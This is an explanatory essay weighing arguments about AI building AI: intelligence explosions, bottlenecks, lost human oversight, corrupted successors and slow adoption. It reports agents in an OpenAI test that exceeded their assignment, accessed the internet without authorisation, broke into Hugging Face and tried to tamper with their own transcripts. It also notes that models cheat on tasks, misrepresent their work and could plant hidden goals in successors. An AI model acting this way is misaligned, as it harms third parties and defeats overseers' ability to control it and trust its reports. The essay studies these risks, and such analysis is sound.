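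Thorstad next compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Similarly, Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies greatly increased their research effort as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. AI researchers would also be left with the harder discoveries, so Thorstad expects their productivity to fall too.

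He also uses the chip figures to argue against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom modelled the growth of machine intelligence as the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. The version of the model that produces an explosion assumes that the difficulty falls as the machine becomes more intelligent. To support this assumption, Bostrom supposed that capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, and said this rate was in line with Moore's law and software advances. But the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant.

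Forethought and Chan et al. accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that the workforce could grow faster than the difficulty. The history of chips offers evidence for both sides. Progress kept its pace for four decades despite falling research productivity because companies kept adding people and money, which they can't do forever. In a fully automated software loop, discoveries would add researchers. Existing estimates suggest that they would add enough to outpace the growing difficulty, but the data are limited and the uncertainty is wide.

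Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster, so a single bottleneck can hold up everything else. Yudkowsky had pointed out that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, will try to find a way round whatever is slowing it down. In Forethought's example, researchers need chips to run experiments, but better algorithms can reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

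This may not work, because results from a small experiment don't always hold for a large model, so researchers may need bigger experiments as the largest training runs grow. Chan and colleagues say the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion, but they don't know whether experiments have to. Data could be another bottleneck, since the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Models can learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the answers, but in biology the check may be a slow and expensive experiment. The argument's defenders have plausible workarounds for these bottlenecks but little evidence that they would be enough.

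Physical limits are a weaker objection to the software version, because Forethought's argument holds hardware fixed from the start. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser circuits are difficult to keep cool, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars, all of which could slow hardware progress. Software must have limits too, and Chan and colleagues agree that the acceleration would have to stop at some point, but there is disagreement over how far away that point is. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. The record for algorithms is mixed. Forethought cites an analysis of many families of algorithms, used on large datasets, over several decades. Close to half of the families had hardly become more efficient, while about a quarter had doubled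 in efficiency in less than a year on average. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* tries to model directly how far AI software is from its limits.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. If this pattern holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing resources to grow faster than exponentially.

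How serious this is depends on the measurement scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in those odds. Chalmers warned that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. The workforce version partly avoids this problem because it can rely on the number of copies instead of a measure of intelligence. But Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

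### Other technologies that feed back

These arguments require the ability to build AI to feed back on itself strongly enough, but not to be unlike every other ability. Other things feed back on themselves too. Better chips run better design software, which helps engineers design better chips. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. In models of this kind, more people have more ideas, and better technology supports more people. Deciding whether building AI is an ordinary research skill or a unique act of making a learner therefore doesn't settle whether to expect an explosion or dwindling gains.

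Chan and colleagues suggest that the difference is how much of the work of building the next generation the current one would do. Chip-design software does some of the engineers' work, but people still do the rest at human speed. AI systems could take over more and more of AI research, so that each improvement in software speeds up a larger share of the work. They also multiply faster than people, because a company can copy a trained model, while it takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a new researcher.

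Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks shows how much the speedup depends on the share of research work that AI systems do. If they did 90% of the work in no time and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go at most ten times faster. At 99%, it would go at most a hundred times faster. If people did none of the work, they would no longer limit the pace, which would then depend on chips, data, training time and the difficulty of finding new ideas.

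## The view that the danger lies in people leaving the work

People slow AI research down, but they also learn from doing it. An engineer who traces a crash learns how the training system behaves and may notice other faults. If an AI system fixes the crash instead, nobody learns those things. For some researchers, this is a reason to worry about AI building AI even if models improve at an ordinary pace, because people could lose their understanding and control of the work.

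Chan and colleagues describe three dangers: AI capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose oversight of AI research, and checks on power could erode. They present all three as results of an intelligence explosion, but oversight can decline without any acceleration. The right response also depends on whether each danger is new. If AI research only makes known dangers arrive sooner, governments and companies mainly need to prepare earlier, but a new danger may need safeguards that don't exist yet.

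### Threats that outrun the response

If AI speeds up AI research, systems that can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks arrive sooner, and so does the disruption of labour markets. Governments then have less time to prepare, or to agree to slow down or leave some capability undeveloped. Chan and colleagues expect the most trouble where AI speeds up a threat more than its remedy. In their example, AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time. Computer security is more balanced, since attackers and defenders both work mostly in software, though a fix only helps once an organisation has installed it.

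The order in which capabilities arrive matters too. A model able to help design a pathogen might come before the safeguards that would stop people misusing it. The order could also help defenders. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that AI might learn to predict when and how attackers will strike before it becomes very useful to attackers. In that case, faster research would leave people better defended at any given level of threat.

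None of these threats is new. Davidson, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, worries that a burst of progress would come just when the most extreme risks are emerging and caution matters most. OpenAI warned in 2023 that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". The problem is the speed of progress, whatever causes it, since a sudden abundance of computing power could have the same effect.

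Speed can still determine whether a danger is manageable, because vaccine factories and parliaments don't work faster when an AI company does. But if AI research speeds up only a little, the danger from speed grows only a little, so this argument gives weak support to the view that AI building AI is dangerous without an explosion. Chan and colleagues add that even AI that outperformed people at everything might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

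### Checking without understanding

Oversight of AI research can fail however fast the research moves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by catching errors in what AI systems produce. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Handing research to AI systems can widen this gap, because there is more code to check and fewer people are close enough to the work to check it.

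People who leave the work lose both the opportunity to find faults and the expertise to recognise them, and each loss makes the other worse. A researcher who never opens a file can't notice an error in it, and after a year of not opening files may miss an error even when looking at it.

Some evidence suggests that this has begun. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined contributions to open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other code. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the ordinary contributions without detectable AI use. Comments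 are only a rough proxy for understanding, since a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it. Open-source projects also may not work as AI companies do.

Staff at the companies describe something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who has days when everything breaks for no reason they can see. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI to learn a new programming library left developers worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, without making them significantly faster on average. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves, but that person can approve the result without knowing how it works.

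Automation has long caused people to lose skills. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this "irony of automation" to AI agents. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), automation erodes expertise even in safety-critical settings.

AI research differs from earlier cases of automation because the automated process produces the next system people have to oversee. An autopilot may dull a pilot's skills, but it doesn't design the next autopilot. If people stop understanding how AI research is done, the loss of understanding can build up from one model to the next. People also understand less to begin with. Bodkin and colleagues note that regulators certify nuclear operators' knowledge of machines whose principles are well understood, whereas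 nobody can yet work out a large model's behaviour from its code and weights.

AI could also narrow the oversight gap. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on oversight, though they might spend it on making models more capable instead. They compare the change to the move from assembly language to modern programming languages. Programmers no longer had to spell out each processor instruction, and could write more complex software that still did roughly what they intended.

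This comparison holds only if AI systems become about as dependable as compilers. Today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and Chan, Winter and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were not building a successor, but they tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which are among the records that would supposedly make AI researchers easier to oversee than human ones.

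### Fewer people who can refuse

Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no one can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. A state whose AI research accelerated sharply could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first. People with secret access to the best system could use it to win over key decision-makers. In the longer run, a government that automated its main functions would need fewer people to cooperate with a seizure of power.

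Ord adds that faster progress widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If progress became ten times faster, a rival three months behind would trail by thirty months of progress at today's pace. Technical leads have upset the balance of power before, so this part of the danger is old, and it depends on a considerable acceleration.

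The falling need for other people's cooperation is newer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that if AI companies employ far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop and release dangerous capabilities. Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Very few people could do the same at a company that needs hardly any researchers, even if its AI systems worked no faster than the people they replaced.

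Any organisation that automates its staff's work loses people who might object, but the danger is more serious when the organisation makes AI. Rivals could preserve some of the checks by catching up, and if AI helped defenders more than attackers, relations between states could even become more stable.

### Corrupted successors and missed warnings

Ord warns that one misaligned system could corrupt every later one. For that to happen, the system must also try to pass on its goals, and its changes to the successor's data, code or tests must get past whoever checks them. Researchers have begun to run experiments on whether flaws pass from one model to the next.

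A misaligned model could deliberately put a fault into its successors, and its influence could continue in them after the company had retired it. Sabotage by employees is an old danger, but a human saboteur has to stay in the job to keep doing damage. A faulty compiler can put a fault into its own next version, but not deliberately. The danger from a misaligned model requires people to have stopped looking closely, but it doesn't require fast progress, since models can inherit a hidden goal even when progress is slow.

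Ord also argues that faster progress could make each new model a bigger step up from the last. If a company releases a model every six months and progress becomes four times faster, each release will bring two years' worth of progress at today's pace, and society will never see the models that would have come in between. Those models might have caused milder harms from which people could learn. The break-in at Hugging Face was a warning of this kind, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were able to investigate it. Large jumps are not a new sort of danger, and a developer could avoid them by releasing models in smaller steps.

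| Danger | What is new | What is only faster |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities outrun society's ability to adapt | Very little | Known threats arrive sooner, while factories and institutions keep their pace |
| People lose oversight | The process they stop understanding makes the next system they must oversee | Skills fade and reviewers fall behind, as in earlier automation |
| Checks on power erode | Those in charge need fewer people who could refuse | A technical lead grows into dominance |
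| One system corrupts its successors | The model itself can be the saboteur, and its influence can outlast it | Accidental faults spread from old software to new |
| Larger jumps between models | Nothing in kind | People meet fewer intermediate models and learn less from mild failures |

The most plausibly new dangers are lost oversight, corrupted successors and a falling need for people who could refuse to do the work. These are also the ones that could arise without an intelligence explosion.

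### What AI researchers told interviewers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. According to the study's abstract, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues count only 14, still a majority, who called the risk serious or primary, based on the study's chart of how each person ranked it.

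Most of the researchers worried about speed. In 18 interviews they described automated AI research as a "meta risk" that amplifies other risks, and one said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 they feared that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, a concern that covers both lost oversight and slow institutions. Concentration of power came up in only six interviews, as did people losing their jobs or relevance.

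Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Interviewees suggested that company staff see progress first-hand, but also that people who already believe in AI progress are more likely to join, and that the companies have investors to impress. They said academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and some feared looking like cranks. The researchers also disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all favoured more transparency.

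Half of the 20 people who gave a clear view on release expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. If they are right, the public may not see the intermediate models whose mild failures Ord hopes people will learn from.

The sample can't show what AI researchers in general think. The interviewers found seven people through their publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement and ten through personal contacts and referrals. People who worry about a subject may also be more willing to discuss it for an hour. The interviews took place before most of the automation that companies reported in 2026.

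### When approval stops meaning much

Conitzer ran a small demonstration of how little a person now has to do. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch in its current environment. The system trained a small model from that one prompt, which gave no real detail on method. When he asked it to improve the model, it tested various changes, apparently with some success.

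The result was far weaker than the AI system that made it, so it was not a successor. Conitzer attributes this largely to scale, since an ordinary user gets little computing power. His work was not a controlled experiment, and he acknowledges that it mostly shows AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, which leaves open whether AI could supply radically new ideas. The routine steps still matter to the question of people leaving the work, because engineers have usually noticed that something was wrong while doing them.

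A company could still require a person to approve each step. Conitzer doubts that this would be much of a safeguard, and compares it to a judge ruling on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to resist a superhuman AI system that argues for building a more capable one.

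In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The proposals ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the proposals varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. Some had in mind a much stronger version of today's AI, confined mostly to computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. The most extreme possibility is AI whose thinking people could not follow at all. Asking people for guidance would then be like asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer does not know which outcome is likely, and he wants that to be clearer before anyone goes ahead.

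He also uses a two-player game to examine why companies or countries might go ahead anyway. A player who starts recursive self-improvement gains 1, and each process started does damage *r* to both players. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. When *r* is ¾, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both then get −½ instead of the 0 they would get if both held back. When *r* is ¼, both gain by starting, and when it is 1½, starting hurts even the player who does it.

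The players' incentives change if two processes are no more dangerous than one, perhaps because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. With *r* at 1½, a player whose rival has already started gets −½ by joining in and −1½ by holding back, so it should join in. If the rival holds back, the player should too. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Once one of them lights candles, the other might as well enjoy candles too, though both would be better off if neither did. An agreement to hold back needs enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, but here it is enough for each side to be confident that the other will keep to it.

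### Faster safety research and "co-improvement"

AI systems could also speed up AI safety research. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working autonomously found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts had. If safety research accelerated as much as the rest of AI research, the loss of human researchers would matter less.

But safety research may not speed up as much, because safety is harder to measure. A test can show whether new training code runs faster, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that a model that hides its misbehaviour can make it hard to tell whether safety is improving. Conitzer objects to handing over all of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The AI system that takes over would itself have to be aligned, so building it would be the last alignment work people did, and the system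 would have to find any mistakes they had made in it. He still favours getting some help from AI. His objection is strongest against full automation, and Chan and colleagues' example is far from that because it is a single problem with a measurable answer.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both researchers at Meta, propose keeping people in the work by building AI systems designed to do research with them, from choosing the problem to analysing the results. Developers would write tests of how well a system collaborates and train it to do better on them, as they have done for programming. Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster than aiming for full autonomy, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people could steer the research at every step.

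They argue for both claims but test neither. They also expect the eventual result to be a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Co-improvement would therefore change how people reach that point and what they learn on the way, but it would not rule out the autonomous loop. Co-improvement is also most attractive while people still contribute to the research. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI can run the whole research cycle, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people by any means. Collaboration could then continue only if companies agreed to it or governments required it.

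Even where people stay, someone has to check whether they still understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research at short notice and question the people responsible. Those people would have to explain the design, code and results without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. If nobody properly understood a quarter of a company's projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of catching at least one of them. The method has no real-world record yet, and they suggest starting with a pilot at a frontier company in which a failed audit would not hold up development.

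## The view that it is ordinary research skill

Sceptics think that building AI is much like other technical research. It takes programming, experiments and careful interpretation of results, and they expect AI systems to speed it up as better tools have sped up other fields. They doubt that improving AI differs in kind from improving any other technology, or that a system able to do it would suddenly gain a large lead over everyone else. Few of them think AI is unimportant; the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for instance, compare it to electricity.

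### Many small discoveries

In their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI system could pull far ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself. Yudkowsky thought this likely and called it "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition of it as a fast, local increase in capability. It would take weeks or hours, and the resulting system could soon produce technology that would take people decades. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. As the blogger Scott Alexander summarizes it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, many people improve many technologies over decades, and each invention helps with others, the way gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

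After another debate with Yudkowsky in 2011, Hanson explained in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the main issue was the size of the discoveries still to come. If a few powerful insights into how thinking works remain undiscovered, a team that found one could build an AI system that was better at finding the next than all other teams combined. After a few rounds, the system might learn so fast that within weeks it knew more than everyone else combined. But if progress comes from many small discoveries, each gives its discoverer only a small advantage, and they still need the thousands that other people make.

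Hanson's evidence for small discoveries came largely from economics. Research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Broadly useful improvements are rare and need many others to support them. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so one discovery is unlikely to improve all of it. He also argued that AI had mostly advanced when cheaper hardware made old methods practical, or when engineers combined many small contributions, as in Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He expected superintelligent systems to get their abilities mainly from computing power and a vast stock of knowledge, which he called content.

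Yudkowsky pointed to the difference between humans and chimpanzees as a sign that a better brain design can matter enormously. Hanson credited culture instead. He argued that language let people pass on discoveries precisely, so knowledge could accumulate without any great improvement in brain design.

Events since then have supported parts of both positions. Frontier models depend on enormous amounts of computing power and text, as Hanson's view would suggest. But Hanson also thought that Cyc, a project to give a computer a large body of knowledge, might still have too little content or the wrong kind. Language models instead got their content by applying a general learning algorithm to text, and the same basic design works for law, chemistry and programming, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. No system has yet overtaken the rest of the world within weeks, but Yudkowsky did not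 say when one would.

Small discoveries might still give one system a large lead if it made enough of them. A reader of Hanson's post suggested that the first AI researcher better than any human might produce ten or a hundred times as many insights a week as the best human. Hanson had partly anticipated this point, noting that any advantage that comes simply from running on computers is available to every competing team. To gain a large lead, a company would therefore need a head start that its rivals could not quickly make up, or discoveries it could keep to itself.

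Companies try to keep their discoveries secret. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies develop similar techniques. But secrecy may not preserve a lead for long. Kapoor and Narayanan think that rivals, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months, but Ord points out that a gap of a few months matters more when progress is faster.

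Hanson accepts that growth could become extremely fast. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy is likely to go through a roughly decade-long transition in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now. Doubling every three months would mean growing sixteenfold in a year, compared with about 5% today. Parliaments and vaccine factories would struggle to keep up with that even if no single AI system or company was in the lead. So Hanson's argument is evidence against a sudden takeover by one system, but it gives little reassurance about the speed of change or the loss of human oversight.

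### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.)

Chollet argued that a mind can't be intelligent apart from its body, its upbringing and the problems it faces. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned a language of perhaps a few thousand words and never seen writing. He concluded that improving a brain on its own would do little good, just as speeding up one conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world.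 He also argued that only civilisation as a whole can build a superhuman AI, and that the AI would be no more able than an individual person to build something greater than itself.

Yudkowsky replied that some minds cope with many more environments than others, even though none copes with all of them. He illustrated this with programs that predict coin flips. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. A better program uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next flip a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) of being heads after *M* heads and *N* tails. After four heads and no tails, for example, the chance is 5/6. On the 73% coin, this program does about as well as the specialised one after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn the bias of a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time. A person can notice that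 heads and tails are alternating, which the rule can't do.

Chollet was right that every one of these predictors needs some experience of the coin, but it does not follow that a learner needs a lot of experience or a long time to get it. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, taught itself Go in three days without the records of human games that an earlier version had used. Yudkowsky also mentioned a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, so combining many minds does not always produce a better one.

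Go, like chess, is an unusually favourable case for self-improvement, whereas an AI researcher needs chips, data and the results of training runs. But an AI system at a company already has these, along with the same code and papers as the engineers around it, so it does not have to replace civilisation before it can help build a better system. Chollet's argument is strong against an AI that improves itself by thought alone, but much weaker against one that works in a well-equipped laboratory.

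The comparison with gifted people is even weaker, because all human brains have roughly the same design and size. Differences between people are therefore little evidence of what a very different machine could do. Similarly, someone who judged what was possible from the most intelligent chimpanzees would wrongly conclude that nobody could walk on the Moon.

Chollet's better argument is about science, which already improves itself. Scientists use earlier discoveries to make instruments and theories that help with later ones, yet he wrote that progress is "measurably linear". He argued that physics did not advance more between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before, and that medicine has improved at a steady rate for decades. He expected any self-improving system to face the same limits, because some part that has not improved holds back the rest, and communication and training take up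 more time.

Yudkowsky broadly accepted this description of recent science but blamed human institutions and brains. Nobody can copy a scientist's knowledge the way a company copies a trained model. Chollet also made the more general claim that no such system grows exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time despite many bottlenecks.

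The economy is a good counterexample to the general claim, but it doesn't settle what will happen to AI research. As Thorstad's example of chips showed, output can grow exponentially even while discoveries become harder to make. The futurist Ramez Naam makes a more recent argument from diminishing returns in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the loop in AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

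Yudkowsky also allowed for bottlenecks. He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with computers to work on but no new physics or biology experiments, and guessed that progress might be only fifty times faster. If computers became a thousand times faster and the researchers stayed the same, he expected progress to speed up at most fivefold. These are guesses, but a fiftyfold speedup would still fit ten years of research into about ten weeks. To rule out a dangerous acceleration, sceptics therefore have to show that bottlenecks would keep the speedup small, not just that they exist.

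Some of Chollet's 2017 description is out of date. He called the AI of the time "hyper specialized" in narrow tasks, such as playing Go or classifying images, but one language model can now write training code, trace a crash and analyse the logs. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) quotes Chollet as saying that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and that it can't do the whole of any job that existed in 2022, not even a translator's. This fits AI companies' accounts of their own research, in which people still choose the goals. But AI could speed up research a great deal by doing many parts of many jobs, without taking over any job completely.

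### Research as a set of services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that AI would improve AI but questioned whether this requires a system that improves itself. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. As AI automates more of these tasks, AI technology improves and can automate still more. Eventually there would be AI services for almost any task, including developing new services.

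An AI company could use one system to propose network designs, another to write training code and a third to test the results. Each would get a limited assignment and stop when it was done. The company would decide which findings to use, and those findings may improve the next versions of all three systems. This process could repeat even though none of the systems has the goal of improving itself or any plan beyond its assignment.

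Drexler contrasted this with the usual picture of a single general agent that redesigns itself out of sight. He thought such agents had no natural role in recursive improvement, because developers could make the same progress without them. He still regarded powerful self-modifying agents as a concern, but saw less reason for anyone to want them.

If he is right, no single AI system has to be able to build a successor. A company as a whole could have that ability, just as a car factory can build a car even though no worker on the assembly line could build one alone. An evaluator who tested each system separately might then find nothing remarkable, even as the company's research sped up every year.

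Drexler's prediction that automation would arrive task by task has held up well. AI companies have handed over coding, debugging and data analysis while people kept most of the planning. His picture of many separate services has held up less well, because companies now give very different tasks to the same general-purpose model. Claude can write code in one session and test it in another. The model can do much more than each session requires, so its limits there come mostly from the instructions and access that people give it.

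The agents that broke into Hugging Face also had limited assignments, but they went far beyond them. OpenAI had not designed them the way Drexler recommends, so the incident does not refute his proposal. It does suggest that a limited assignment is a weak safeguard when it is given to a capable general agent.

At EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, Drexler also described AI technology advancing "at AI speed" and said that this was already happening in small steps. A group of services could cause an intelligence explosion if together they did nearly all the research. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, allows that services might be safer and easier to control than agents, but notes that people could still misuse them. It would also remain difficult to direct them toward broadly beneficial results. Drexler's argument mainly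 lessens concern about one danger, that an AI system with its own goals takes charge of designing its successors, and only if companies choose to build services of this kind.

### A ladder of programming tools

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most direct argument against the idea that building a system that learns is a special ability. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes the history of computing as a ladder of generality, with machine learning as one rung. Each rung builds on the ones below it and reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task.

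A spam filter illustrates the ladder. On the lowest rung, engineers have to build or rewire a machine for the job. With a programmable computer, they can write rules instead. With a learning algorithm, they need only supply labelled mail. With a language model, a user can ask it to put the junk in a separate folder. At each step, the machine fills in more of what people used to specify. People also use each rung to build the next, since they write learning algorithms in programming languages and now ask language models to write training code.

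On this view, an AI system that writes a learning algorithm is doing a more general kind of programming. Programming tools were producing other programs long before machine learning, so it is hard to argue that the ability to build AI is unique simply because its product has abilities of its own.

The history of programming does not show that the next method will be like the earlier ones, however. People designed every method so far, even when they used the previous one to build it. If an AI system designed the next method, and the result could design the one after that, people would no longer be designing them. Even if the new method were a natural continuation of programming, its consequences could be very different.

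Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) said that AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement. That claim was more defensible for a fully autonomous loop than for AI that assists researchers. According to Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a later METR study found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some readers doubted the result because the public version left out so much of the evidence, or because Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster. Neither the study nor Anthropic's statements describe a loop that runs without people.

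### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument does not depend on how soon AI systems start improving AI in a loop. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, the early adoption of those products, and the slower changes that organisations and laws then have to make. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. An AI system that improves AI speeds up invention, but a hospital still has to change its procedures before patients benefit. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that he expects AI to transform society over decades, not months or years.

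Their guide gives examples of slow adoption. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though the drawbacks of keeping it are plain. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Some barriers, unlike those in air traffic control, can be removed quickly by a product update. When OpenAI introduced GPT‑5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply.

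Slow adoption is also much less of an obstacle inside an AI company, because its researchers can start using a new model without waiting for a hospital or a regulator to change anything. The model can therefore affect AI research years before it affects the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (2026) that attackers can also cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. To limit misuse, they rely on society's ability to defend itself instead of on slow adoption, and they want governments to strengthen that ability.

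Their guide makes a more confident claim about the danger from AI systems themselves. It claims that people can keep AI under control even without giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that control is harder than the guide suggests, although one failure does not show that it is impossible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think there is less room above human ability than many people suppose. Computation gives machines a decisive advantage in chess, but they doubt it would in forecasting elections, where some error comes from events nobody could foresee. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as anything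 could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were not talking about biological limits, because they count the tools people use, including AI, as part of human ability. This is a fair clarification, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because if a team of forecasters wins by relying heavily on an AI system, it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the people.

In September 2026, Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic on how much of its research Claude was leading. He warned against mistaking the delegation of tasks for the automation of a whole process, or either of these for faster progress. He noted that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Similarly, individual scientists have become more productive while scientific progress as a whole has slowed by most measures,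 and AI might make this worse if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas. In experiments with research agents, he and Kapoor found weaknesses in the agents' creativity and judgement, but he did not base his argument on these because they may soon disappear.

He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would still do the necessary but hard-to-describe work between those tasks, and would continue to limit the pace. This is plausible for current systems, but it assumes that AI won't also learn that work. Models already use examples to learn many skills that nobody can fully describe. If they also learned to choose research directions and notice when a result looks wrong, people could have very little left to do.

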